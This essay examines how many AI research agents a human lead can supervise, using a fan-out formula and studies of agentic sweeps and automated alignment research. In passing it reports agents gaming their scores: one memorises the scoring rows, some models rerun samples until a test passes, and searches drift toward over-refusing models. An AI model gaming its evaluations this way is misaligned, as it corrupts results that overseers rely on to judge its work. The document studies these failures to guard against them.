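# Which alignment research can be spread across many AI agents and which needs close human direction

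## What limits the number of AI agents one researcher can direct

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out whether they do. It includes training models against a measured score, testing them for deception, mapping what a network represents internally, and deciding what a word like "deception" should mean. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is one running copy of an AI model that has tools, such as a terminal and access to computing hardware, and works on a research task by itself for minutes to days. The lead is the human researcher who sets the tasks and is responsible for the results. The lead writes a brief that states the question, the code and data to use, and what counts as success, then starts one or more agents on it and gets back code, numbers and a written account. The lead may read all of this, read a sample, or rely on an automatic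 test to check most of it. When an agent makes a mistake, the lead usually has to find and fix it.

A lead's span is the number of agents they direct at the same time. Starting another copy of a model takes one command, so apart from the computing bill, only the lead's attention limits the span. How much attention a task needs depends on the kind of work. Organisation theorists studied the same problem in factories, warehouses and laboratories half a century ago, and three properties of work that they described also apply to agents.

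### Routine, decomposable and checkable work

In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed classifying work by how often exceptional cases arise and whether there is a known method for handling them. Routine work has few exceptions and a known method. Engineering has many exceptions but established ways of analysing them, while nonroutine work has many exceptions and no such ways. Rerunning an existing training script with a different learning rate is a routine research task. Because routine tasks bring few surprises, an agent can work on them for long stretches without asking the lead a question, and it botches few results.

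James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action*, also of 1967, describes three ways the parts of an organisation can depend on one another. In pooled interdependence, each part contributes to the whole but needs nothing from the others, as with the branches of a restaurant chain. In sequential interdependence, one part's output is the next part's input. In reciprocal interdependence, the work goes back and forth. According to the book's propositions, as collected in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations coordinate pooled interdependence through common rules, sequential interdependence through schedules, and reciprocal interdependence through mutual adjustment. Thompson expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent positions together in one small group, because mutual adjustment takes the most effort.

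A task is decomposable, or has pooled interdependence, if it divides into parts that different agents can do without knowing about one another. One brief can then cover any number of agents. If the parts depend on one another, somebody has to carry findings between agents. Agents can do some of this by messaging each other, but then the lead has to follow their messages too.

The idea of checkability comes from the problem of control in organizations. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, observed that a manager can monitor only people's behaviour and its output. Monitoring behaviour works if the manager knows which steps lead to the result. In a tin-can plant, correct steps produce good cans, so nobody has to inspect them. Measuring output works if the result is easy to measure. Nobody can write rules for a fashion buyer, but the store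 has a record of the markdowns on leftover dresses. The Apollo programme allowed both kinds of control. Ouchi's example of work that allows neither is a research laboratory, because nobody can list the steps that lead to a discovery, and people may take ten to fifty years to appreciate one.

For the laboratory, Ouchi recommended clan control, which means selecting people who already hold the right values and maintaining those values through seminars, conferences and publication. This suits AI agents poorly, because alignment research is trying to find out, among other things, whether an agent shares its lead's objectives. Watching behaviour is easier in one respect than it was for Ouchi's managers, because software can log every command an agent runs. But reading logs takes time, and the lead still has to know what the right steps were.

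A task is checkable if the lead can reliably recognise a wrong result with much less effort than doing the work would take. The parts division of a large company, which Ouchi had worked with for two years, illustrates the benefit of easy checking. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, including three managers, and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. Purchasing agents compared quotes from three or four manufacturers, so they didn't need to judge how well anyone ran a factory. The warehouse foremen had no prices to compare and had to watch people work. Purchasing managers had, if anything, slightly fewer people under them than warehouse managers. The difference was in how much outside work each employee could oversee, which in purchasing was roughly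 4,500 items a year. A lead with many AI agents is like a purchasing agent, and the AI agents are like the suppliers.

Some research problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that success is scored as a number a program can compute. Computing the score takes almost no effort, but the number may measure the wrong thing, so an outcome-gradable problem is not always checkable. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes a robot that scores well because it is closing fast on its target, even though it is heading into a dead end and will have to back out.

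### How spans varied in factories and schools

Management writers spent decades trying to determine the right span of control, the number of subordinates one manager should have. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) cites one writer in the 1930s who argued for four and another in the 1950s who argued for six. The British researcher Joan Woodward compared more than 200 industrial firms, grouped by whether they made single units or small runs to a customer's order, such as ships (unit production), made large batches on assembly lines (mass production), or ran continuous processes, such as chemicals (continuous production). Chief executives had a median of six people reporting to them, and at most twelve. First-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and had as many as 90. Supervisors in unit and continuous production had low spans, according to MDWiki's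 *Joan Woodward*.

So spans varied with the type of production. Luther Gulick had already given a reason to expect this in the 1937 essay that Meier and Bohte set out to test. If all subordinates do the same task with the same inputs, their jobs can become routine, and one person can supervise more of them. The low spans in continuous production don't fit the expectation that more automation brings wider spans. A plausible explanation is that once machinery does the routine work, the remaining people handle exceptions, which need supervision.

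Woodward also found that successful firms of one type had similar spans, which suggests a best span for each kind of work. That part of her finding looks weaker. Meier and Bohte studied 678 Texas school districts, which all do much the same job, and found that spans affected performance, but not in the way Woodward proposed. The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per administrator, and the ratio varied tenfold, from 3.0 to 30.5. Central-office staff who supervised other administrators averaged a span of only 2.4.

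### The fan-out formula

Factory data give no way to calculate a span for a new kind of work. Research on robots does. Olsen and Goodrich wanted to know how many robots one operator could run, and they started from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. Suppose a robot needs h minutes of attention and then works for T minutes before it needs attention again. It takes up h/(T + h) of the operator's time. The number of robots that fills the operator's time is the inverse of that share, which they called fan-out:

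N = (T + h) / h

If a robot runs for nine minutes after each minute of instruction, it takes a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can run ten robots. For AI agents, T is the time an agent works alone on a task, h is the human time the task takes, and N is the largest number of agents the lead researcher can direct without any of them having to wait for the lead.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with students who competed for prize money by steering simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Each maze had 18 robots, and there were three types. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and kept going, and the third planned a path around obstacles it detected nearby. Average fan-out, measured as the number of robots moving at once, was 1.46 for the simple robots, 2.94 for the bouncing ones and 5.11 for the planners. The planners reached 9.09 in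 mazes with fewer obstacles. The attention each robot needed, which Olsen and Wood computed from activity time and fan-out, was about the same for all three types, as the formula requires when the controls are identical. The formula did not hold at very low fan-out, where students were busy steering a single robot and the nature of the work changed.

The experiments used students and simulations and never measured the attention figure directly, so they support the shape of the formula more than any particular number. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could run unattended by setting it loose and timing it. The results were consistently too high, because users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming and gave shorter goals to robots they did not trust. Similarly, an agent that can work alone for eight hours has a T below 480 minutes if its lead checks on it every hour.

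### What goes into the human time per task

Olsen and Goodrich divide the operator's effort into choosing which robot to attend to, getting back into its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that as a command. For research agents, a split by what the lead actually does with a task is more useful. The following one is an extension of the robot formula and does not appear in either paper:

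h = d/k + q·c + p·r

The lead spends d minutes on a brief that k agents share, reads a share q of the outputs at c minutes each, and repairs the share p that fail at r minutes each. Work that can be split up allows a large k, and work that is easy to check allows a small q or c. Routine work keeps p low and usually makes T longer.

The numbers in the table's two examples are assumed, not measured. One example is a hyperparameter sweep, in which agents train the same model many times with different settings. The other is a conceptual memo, for example on what would count as evidence that a model is deceiving its developers.

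| | Meaning | Sweep | Conceptual memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | minutes an agent works alone | 480 | 30 |
| d | minutes to write the brief | 60 | 30 |
| k | agents sharing the brief | 200 | 1 |
| q | share of outputs the lead reads | 0.02 | 1 |
| c | minutes per reading | 10 | 60 |
| p | share of outputs that fail | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| r | minutes per repair | 30 | 60 |
| h | human minutes per task | 0.8 | 120 |
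| N | fan-out | 601 | 1.25 |

For the sweep, h = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8, and N = 480.8/0.8 = 601. For the memo, h = 30 + 60 + 30 = 120, and N = 150/120 = 1.25. N overstates the number of agents at work, especially for the memo, because it includes agents that are idle while the lead briefs them and reads their work. Each agent is active for only T out of every T + h minutes, so the average number at work is T/h, which is 600 for the sweep and 0.25 for the memo.

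The sweep's N of 601 is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If every agent needed its own brief (k = 1), h would be 60.5 and N about 9. If the lead read every output, N would be 46. If a fifth of the runs failed instead of a hundredth, N would be 75. So a task can support hundreds of agents only if it is decomposable, checkable and routine.

The formula has no penalty for leaving outputs unchecked, so setting q to zero raises N to 801. The term p·r counts only failures that somebody notices or an automatic test catches. If 5% of the runs in the sweep were wrong in a way that no test caught, about 30 of the 601 outputs would be bad, and a lead who read 2% of the outputs would on average find fewer than one of them. An N of 601 is only useful if a quick test catches most errors before the lead samples anything. A mistake in the brief is worse, because all 200 agents that share it will repeat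 it.

There are other reasons to treat N as a ceiling. The calculation assumes that agents finish at evenly spaced times, but if fifty finish together, most of them wait. It leaves the lead no time for anything else. It also assumes that the tasks are independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) do explicitly in a later model of one operator with many robots. Finally, it treats h as fixed, whereas Olsen and Goodrich expected h to grow with the number of robots, because it gets harder to choose which one to attend to and to remember what each was doing. They thought that getting back into a robot's situation was probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robot. If this added one minute per task, the limit for the sweep would fall from 601 agents to 268.

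### Why faster agents shrink the span

One of Olsen and Wood's experiments changed only the robots' speed. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, they ran into obstacles sooner, so the time they ran between commands fell from 13.54 to 4.04, and fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The attention each robot needed also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, presumably because there were fewer robots to keep track of, but this drop was far too small to offset the shorter running time.

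The same should happen with agents. If the agents in the sweep became ten times as fast, T would fall to 48 minutes and N to 61. At 0.8 minutes of attention per run, the lead could still handle 75 runs an hour, but would need fewer agents to keep up that pace. To get ten times as many results, h would have to fall to 0.08 minutes, which means that briefing, checking and repair would all have to take a tenth as long. The limit is clearer for the memo, because the lead's two hours already take up most of the time. If an agent wrote the memo in three minutes instead of thirty, the lead would still finish only one every two hours.

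Directing many agents is therefore also not an achievement in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that simply slowing a robot down makes it more tolerant of neglect.

### Africa's sorting of alignment research

All of this applies to work in general. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment research in particular. Africa wrote the note, dated March 14, to help decide where his own team should put its effort. He names five properties that govern how soon AI takes over a research task: the effort needed to verify its output, how clearly it is specified, how fast and tight its feedback loop is, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many domains it draws on. He thinks these properties tend to cluster, and he uses the clusters to define four categories.

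Category A is technical work that is already specified. Africa's examples include running a benchmark suite on a new model, proving a lemma when the strategy is clear, and training a sparse autoencoder (a small network that separates a model's internal activity into features) on a given layer with given settings. Category B is open-ended technical work within one domain, such as working out what a feature represents or designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Category C is formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa expects AI to take over little of this work within 18 months. Category D is conceptual and strategic judgment about which directions are worth pursuing,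 what a research agenda should be, and how far to trust a model when there are several kinds of evidence.

Easy verification is the same as checkability. Good specification is a large part of what makes work routine, and it shortens the brief. Plentiful training data should lower the failure rate p, although it depends on what AI developers have collected and not on the task itself. Decomposability has no clear counterpart on Africa's list. Work that draws on many domains is probably hard to split up, but so is a long proof within a single domain in which each step depends on the last. Decomposability is missing because Africa asks whether an AI can do a task at all, while the span depends on how many copies can work on it at the same time. An agent may be able to carry out a chain of twenty dependent experiments well, but a lead would gain nothing from putting twenty agents on it.

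Fast feedback helps if the agent can get it without the lead, by running a test, seeing it fail and trying again, because fewer bad results then reach the lead. If the feedback has to come from the lead, a faster cycle means more frequent interruptions and a short T.

The categories are one researcher's judgment, and the evidence for them is uneven. For A and B he cites benchmarks, and scores on some of them were rising fast when he wrote. To show AI's progress on open-ended technical work, he reports a best score of 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. For C he calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!" and asks readers for benchmarks. He also lists as a possible crux his assumption that properties such as verifiability and specification will be hard to overcome by scaling alone.

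Africa thinks better ways to check claims, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a formalisation, would speed up C and D most. The formula gives some idea of how much that would help a lead. Cutting the reading time for the conceptual memo from 60 minutes to 5 raises N only from 1.25 to about 1.5, because the brief and the repairs still take an hour together. But when Africa describes how AI helps with formalisation, he says it generates twenty candidates and he evaluates them. If one brief serves twenty agents and the lead throws bad memos away instead of repairing them, reading is nearly all the lead has left to do. N is then still about 1.5 at 60 minutes per memo, but 5.6 at 5 minutes.

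## Hyperparameter sweeps

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training and that training doesn't change. Suppose a team is fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for help with weapons without getting worse at everything else. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and here the team adds two of them together:

L = L_task + λ · L_safety

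The first term measures errors on ordinary work, and the second grows when the model complies with a harmful request. The weight λ is a hyperparameter. If it is too small, the model keeps complying, and if it is too large, the model also starts refusing harmless questions. Nobody can work out the right value in advance, so the team runs a sweep, training the model at many values and comparing the results. Another hyperparameter is the strength of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, for instance to make its answers more honest. A vector that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong garbles the text.

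### Grid search, random search and successive halving

Most sweeps cover several hyperparameters at once. In a grid search, the team picks a few values for each and tries every combination. Three values of four hyperparameters make 3⁴ = 81 settings, and a fifth hyperparameter makes it 243. Random search draws the 81 settings at random from the same ranges. This is usually better if only one or two of the hyperparameters matter much, because random search tries 81 different values of λ, while the grid tries three values 27 times each.

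Both methods train every setting to the end, including the hopeless ones. Successive halving avoids this by using short runs to rule out poor settings cheaply, as *DEHB* (2021) explains. It gives every setting a small amount of training, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more, and repeats. Despite the name, the usual fraction is a third, which is the default in *Hyperband* (2016). With 81 settings, where a full run costs 81 units of compute, the search has five rungs:

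| Rung | Settings | Units per setting | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search uses 405 units, compared with 81 × 81 = 6,561 for running every setting in full. If the remaining settings continue from a saved copy instead of starting again, it uses 297.

A setting that would have won in the end may look bad early on. With a large λ, for example, a model might first learn to refuse everything and only later to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the first cut would remove it. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several searches that differ in how many settings they start with and how long they first train each one. For the 81-setting case, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives five searches. The most aggressive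 is the one in the table, and the most cautious trains five settings, all in full. Each search uses at most 405 units, so all five together use less than a third of the 6,561 needed to train all 81 settings in full.

### What an agent adds to a fixed algorithm

None of these algorithms needs an AI agent, because a short script can launch the runs, compare the scores and stop the worst runs. But the script can't read the log of a crashed run and fix the code, and it can't add a hyperparameter that nobody listed.

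In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had two agents, one running Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, propose experiments on predicting collisions from dashcam video. The system completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on up to 16 GPUs. When a run crashed, a language model diagnosed the error and patched the code, and 52 of its 64 attempts worked the first time. Fixing four bugs in the surrounding infrastructure accounted for most of the improvement over the whole campaign.

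After the last fix, the agents' first 50 experiments reached a score of 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for settings drawn at random. The agents' own experiments shuffled into random order reached 0.988. So the agents proposed good candidates, but the order in which they tried them didn't help. These figures need an independent check because Li built the system and is the paper's only author, and because the paper's headline best score of 0.9245 is hard to reconcile with 0.985 after 50 runs.

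*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning a small language model in five-minute runs. Each method got 24 hours of GPU time, with three random seeds. The score measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, and lower is better. All methods started from a score of about 0.991.

| Method | Best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
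|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing among 14 hyperparameters (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE, a classical optimiser | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Hybrid of optimiser and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Classical optimisers model which settings have done well and use that to choose the next one. An agent confined to the same 14 hyperparameters barely moved from its starting point and did worse than random search. Letting the agent edit the code helped a lot. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing still falls short of the best classical methods, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the gap to TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between seeds. The best results came from a hybrid in which a classical optimiser proposes every setting and, on 30% of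 the trials, a language model sees the optimiser's internal state and may override the proposal. This is one task, and the strongest model in the test has since had several successors. Still, the sensible arrangement for an ordinary sweep seems to be an agent that runs a classical optimiser and focuses on editing the code and handling crashes.

Agents may also notice when a sweep is pointless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, classified the 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow to moderate. One of those agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a configuration setting for months. A sweep of that setting would have trained the same model repeatedly, and any differences between runs would have been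 noise. METR does not know how many failed attempts preceded the four records, how much compute they took, or how closely humans directed the agents.

### Speeding up training code and tuning overnight

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative.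 The task also suits an unattended agent unusually well, because timing and a fixed set of checks show whether an attempt worked, and timing noise hardly matters when the gain is 52x.

Tuning a model's quality is noisier. The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent gets a training script and typically five minutes of GPU time per experiment. It edits the script, keeps the change if the score on validation data improves, and otherwise reverts it. VentureBeat reports 126 experiments in one overnight run. In a two-day run, according to Fortune (2026), the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The figures are Karpathy's own. Testing on the larger model is a useful check because the agent hadn't tuned on it, but the test can't show which of the 20 changes reduced the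 training time.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much bigger trial the company ran, with 153 autonomous runs and 18 models, some lasting up to eight days. Each agent got a rulebook and one short message, had no internet access, and had to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, the human record was 2,600, and the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. Almost all the models found similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, but they differed in how they handled noise. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad seed or a crash they had caused themselves. Stronger ones retested borderline results on three seeds and retried failed ideas when the recipe had changed.

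### Selection from noise

Suppose 150 settings are equally good, and each is tested on 400 questions. At 80% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 2 points. The lead picks the setting with the highest score. The highest of K independent, normally distributed scores is on average κ standard errors above the true value. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 150 it is about 2.65, so the winner looks on average 2.65 × 2 = 5.3 points better than it is.

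Usually some settings really are better than others. If the true scores have standard deviation s and each measurement has standard error e, the winner's average lead over the field is κ·√(s² + e²), of which only the share s²/(s² + e²) is real. With s and e both at 2 points, the best of 150 settings looks 7.5 points above average but is really about 3.7 above. A sweep of 1,000 equally good settings would overstate its winner by 6.5 points, compared with 5.3 for 150, so the number of settings matters less than the error of each measurement. If all the settings answer the same questions, some of the luck is common to all of them, so the bias is smaller.

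Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. They compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions that the loop had not used for selection. The loop's score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 questions for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. The scores in the table of tuning methods have a similar problem, since each is the best of several hundred trials on the validation data.

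Rerunning the leading settings with fresh seeds reduces the effect of luck in particular training runs. After a sweep of 150 settings, the lead could have the agents rerun the top ten with four new seeds each and discard the old scores. This takes 40 more runs and, if the noise comes from the seeds, halves the standard error to 1 point. Even if the ten settings were equally good, the best score would still be about 1.5 points too high. Fresh seeds also don't correct for a setting that happens to suit the particular test questions.

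The lead needs a held-out test for that, meaning data that the agents never see and that is used only to check whether a result carries over. Scoring the final winner on it once gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A held-out test also catches agents that exploit the score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran agents in identical loops on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its solution general even when that lowered its score, while another memorised the rows the loop used for scoring. Both agents behaved this way in all their runs. A lead who looked only at the score would have preferred the agent that memorised.

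The third remedy is to fix the rule for accepting a result before the sweep starts. The agents in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first run an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise in its score, then accept a gain only if it exceeds that noise by a set margin. Prime Intellect required eight runs on fixed seeds that the agent could not change. Their average had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would exceed about once in a thousand tries, and a frozen script checked this. The company added such constraints because some models in earlier trials had run extra samples until the statistical test passed. A strict rule does not guarantee a better model, though. Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried beat simply keeping any change that improved the score.

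### What the lead still decides, and for how many agents

Sweeps are the most routine work in alignment research, and most of the problems that come up are crashes that an agent can repair. Failures that don't cause a crash are more dangerous. In Li's campaign, about 7,500 of the 10,469 experiments finished before the last infrastructure bug was fixed.

Grid and random search are fully decomposable, and successive halving needs only a comparison at the end of each rung. A loop like autoresearch is less decomposable because each experiment starts from the previous result, so each agent needs its own loop. Sweeps are also highly checkable, since a rerun on held-out data takes very little of the lead's time, but the rerun checks only the metric it uses.

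Choosing the metric is therefore the lead's main job. If the metric in the refusal example counts only refusals of harmful requests, the sweep will favour a large λ and a model that refuses nearly everything, and that model will also score well on the held-out test. The lead sets the search range and the compute budget as well. An optimiser can't find a good value outside the range, and the budget limits how many settings the agents can try. The agents should log every attempt, since nobody can estimate the selection bias without knowing how many were made. The brief has to include the stopping rule too, or an agent may stop at a lucky score.

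The fan-out formula gives a span of roughly 167 agents if an agent runs one sweep in 480 minutes and the lead spends 2.9 minutes on each sweep. Those 2.9 minutes are made up of 0.4 for writing the brief (60 minutes, shared by 150 sweeps of the same design), 1 for reading results (a tenth of them, at 10 minutes each) and 1.5 for handling failures (5% of sweeps, at 30 minutes each). The shared brief is plausible because Prime Intellect used a single rulebook for 153 runs. The other numbers are guesses, and more cautious than in the earlier sweep example because silent bugs and memorised answers get past automatic checks. Hardware may run out first, since 167 agents would need 1,336 GPUs if each used eight, as in Prime Intellect's trial.

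## Searching for training methods against a measured score

In a hyperparameter sweep, the lead picks the training method and the agents look for good settings. Agents can also look for the method itself. An agent reads the literature, devises a training method, writes and runs the code, and sends the result to a program that returns a score, which the agent then tries to beat. Anthropic calls agents that work this way automated alignment researchers (AARs). Most of the evidence on how well such searches work and how much direction they need comes from two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in April and August 2026.

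### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem with two language models. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for the human and labels the training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The goal is for the student to perform better than its teacher, and ideally as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

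Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that answers 65% correctly recovers a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

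The teacher in the April study had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23 on held-out test data.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each agent had its own sandbox and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. They shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

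The comparison favors the agents. The two authors had at most 14 person-days and tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new methods. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data served to select methods, which biased the best score upward, as in any large sweep. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though, because five quite different methods that Wen and colleagues describe scored between 0.62 and 0.93.

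The method that scored 0.78 treats each of the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. It estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about an example, using signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student gives the same label. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the student's own prediction, which gives a probability for each label. The method trains the student on these probabilities, updates them, and trains it again.

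The agents' methods only partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well two of them worked for judging whether mathematics solutions and code are correct. The researchers could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

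Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. They think the untrained model's preferences were too weak a signal for correcting labels, and suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. One failed attempt is little evidence about the other methods. But it does show that a method with a high score on small models still needs testing at full scale, which people did in this study.

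Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, which makes it unusually well suited to automation. Most alignment work has no such measure, but some of it comes closer than one might expect, because researchers have already built benchmarks for many common faults in models.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger study in which agents tried to train such faults away. Their paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They also qualified two claims in the abstract. It now describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability rather than "preserving" it, and the human researchers' proposals as "one-shot methods". The main results didn't change.

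The study covered ten failures, each in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a survey for the team. In each cycle of work, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before any results existed. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and any training data from a larger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

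For each benchmark, the study computes the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 33%. If it closes nothing on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a good score by solving only the easy benchmarks.

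The first PDF shows how many methods the agents tried and how far the best accepted one got:

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for the goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | stating known falsehoods under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
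| Social bias | letting a person's group shape the answer | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims the source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

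These counts add up to 1,660, slightly more than the study's stated total of 1,601 methods. More attempts didn't bring more progress, and sycophancy improved the least despite having the most attempts.

The top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains mostly held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study provided.

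Using several benchmarks per failure probably explains much of this success. Chen and colleagues ran one team against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it left the model worse than before on a third. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each searching against a different benchmark. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, its best method scored on average within 0.03 of the untrained model. A lead who picks one benchmark may get a method that works only on that benchmark, and adding more agents won't fix that.

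The last part of a search may also bring little improvement. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran methods from different points on the leaderboard through the audit, which scores harmful behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the method at the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods on each of two failures are too few to show that the returns flatten. Still, the result gives a research lead some reason to stop a search early and work on better benchmarks instead.

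### A gate that lets large drops through

The August study also ran three capability tests on every trained model: 300 knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems, and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The study rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on any test was entirely below the untrained model's.

This is a weak test. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each interval extends more than 6 points either side, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the reward-hacking method lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. All of these drops passed the test. Any one drop could be noise,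 but if the methods had no real effect, instruction following would get worse on all ten failures only about once in a thousand times.

The trained and untrained models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would detect smaller drops without taking more of the lead's time. Adding questions would also help, but the researchers kept the tests short because the program runs them for every method.

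Two longer runs in the same study show how hard a search pushes against a gate. Twelve agents worked for seven days on a model with 32 billion parameters, and twelve more on one with 72 billion. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as scored by the audit. A model can look safer by refusing more, so the gate rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained one.

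On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. The best accepted method only just passed the refusal check, and the winner on the larger model passed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. Without this check, the search would have chosen a model that refuses too much. The agents are likely to find high-scoring methods with side effects that the checks don't measure, so a lead has to think of those side effects before the search starts.

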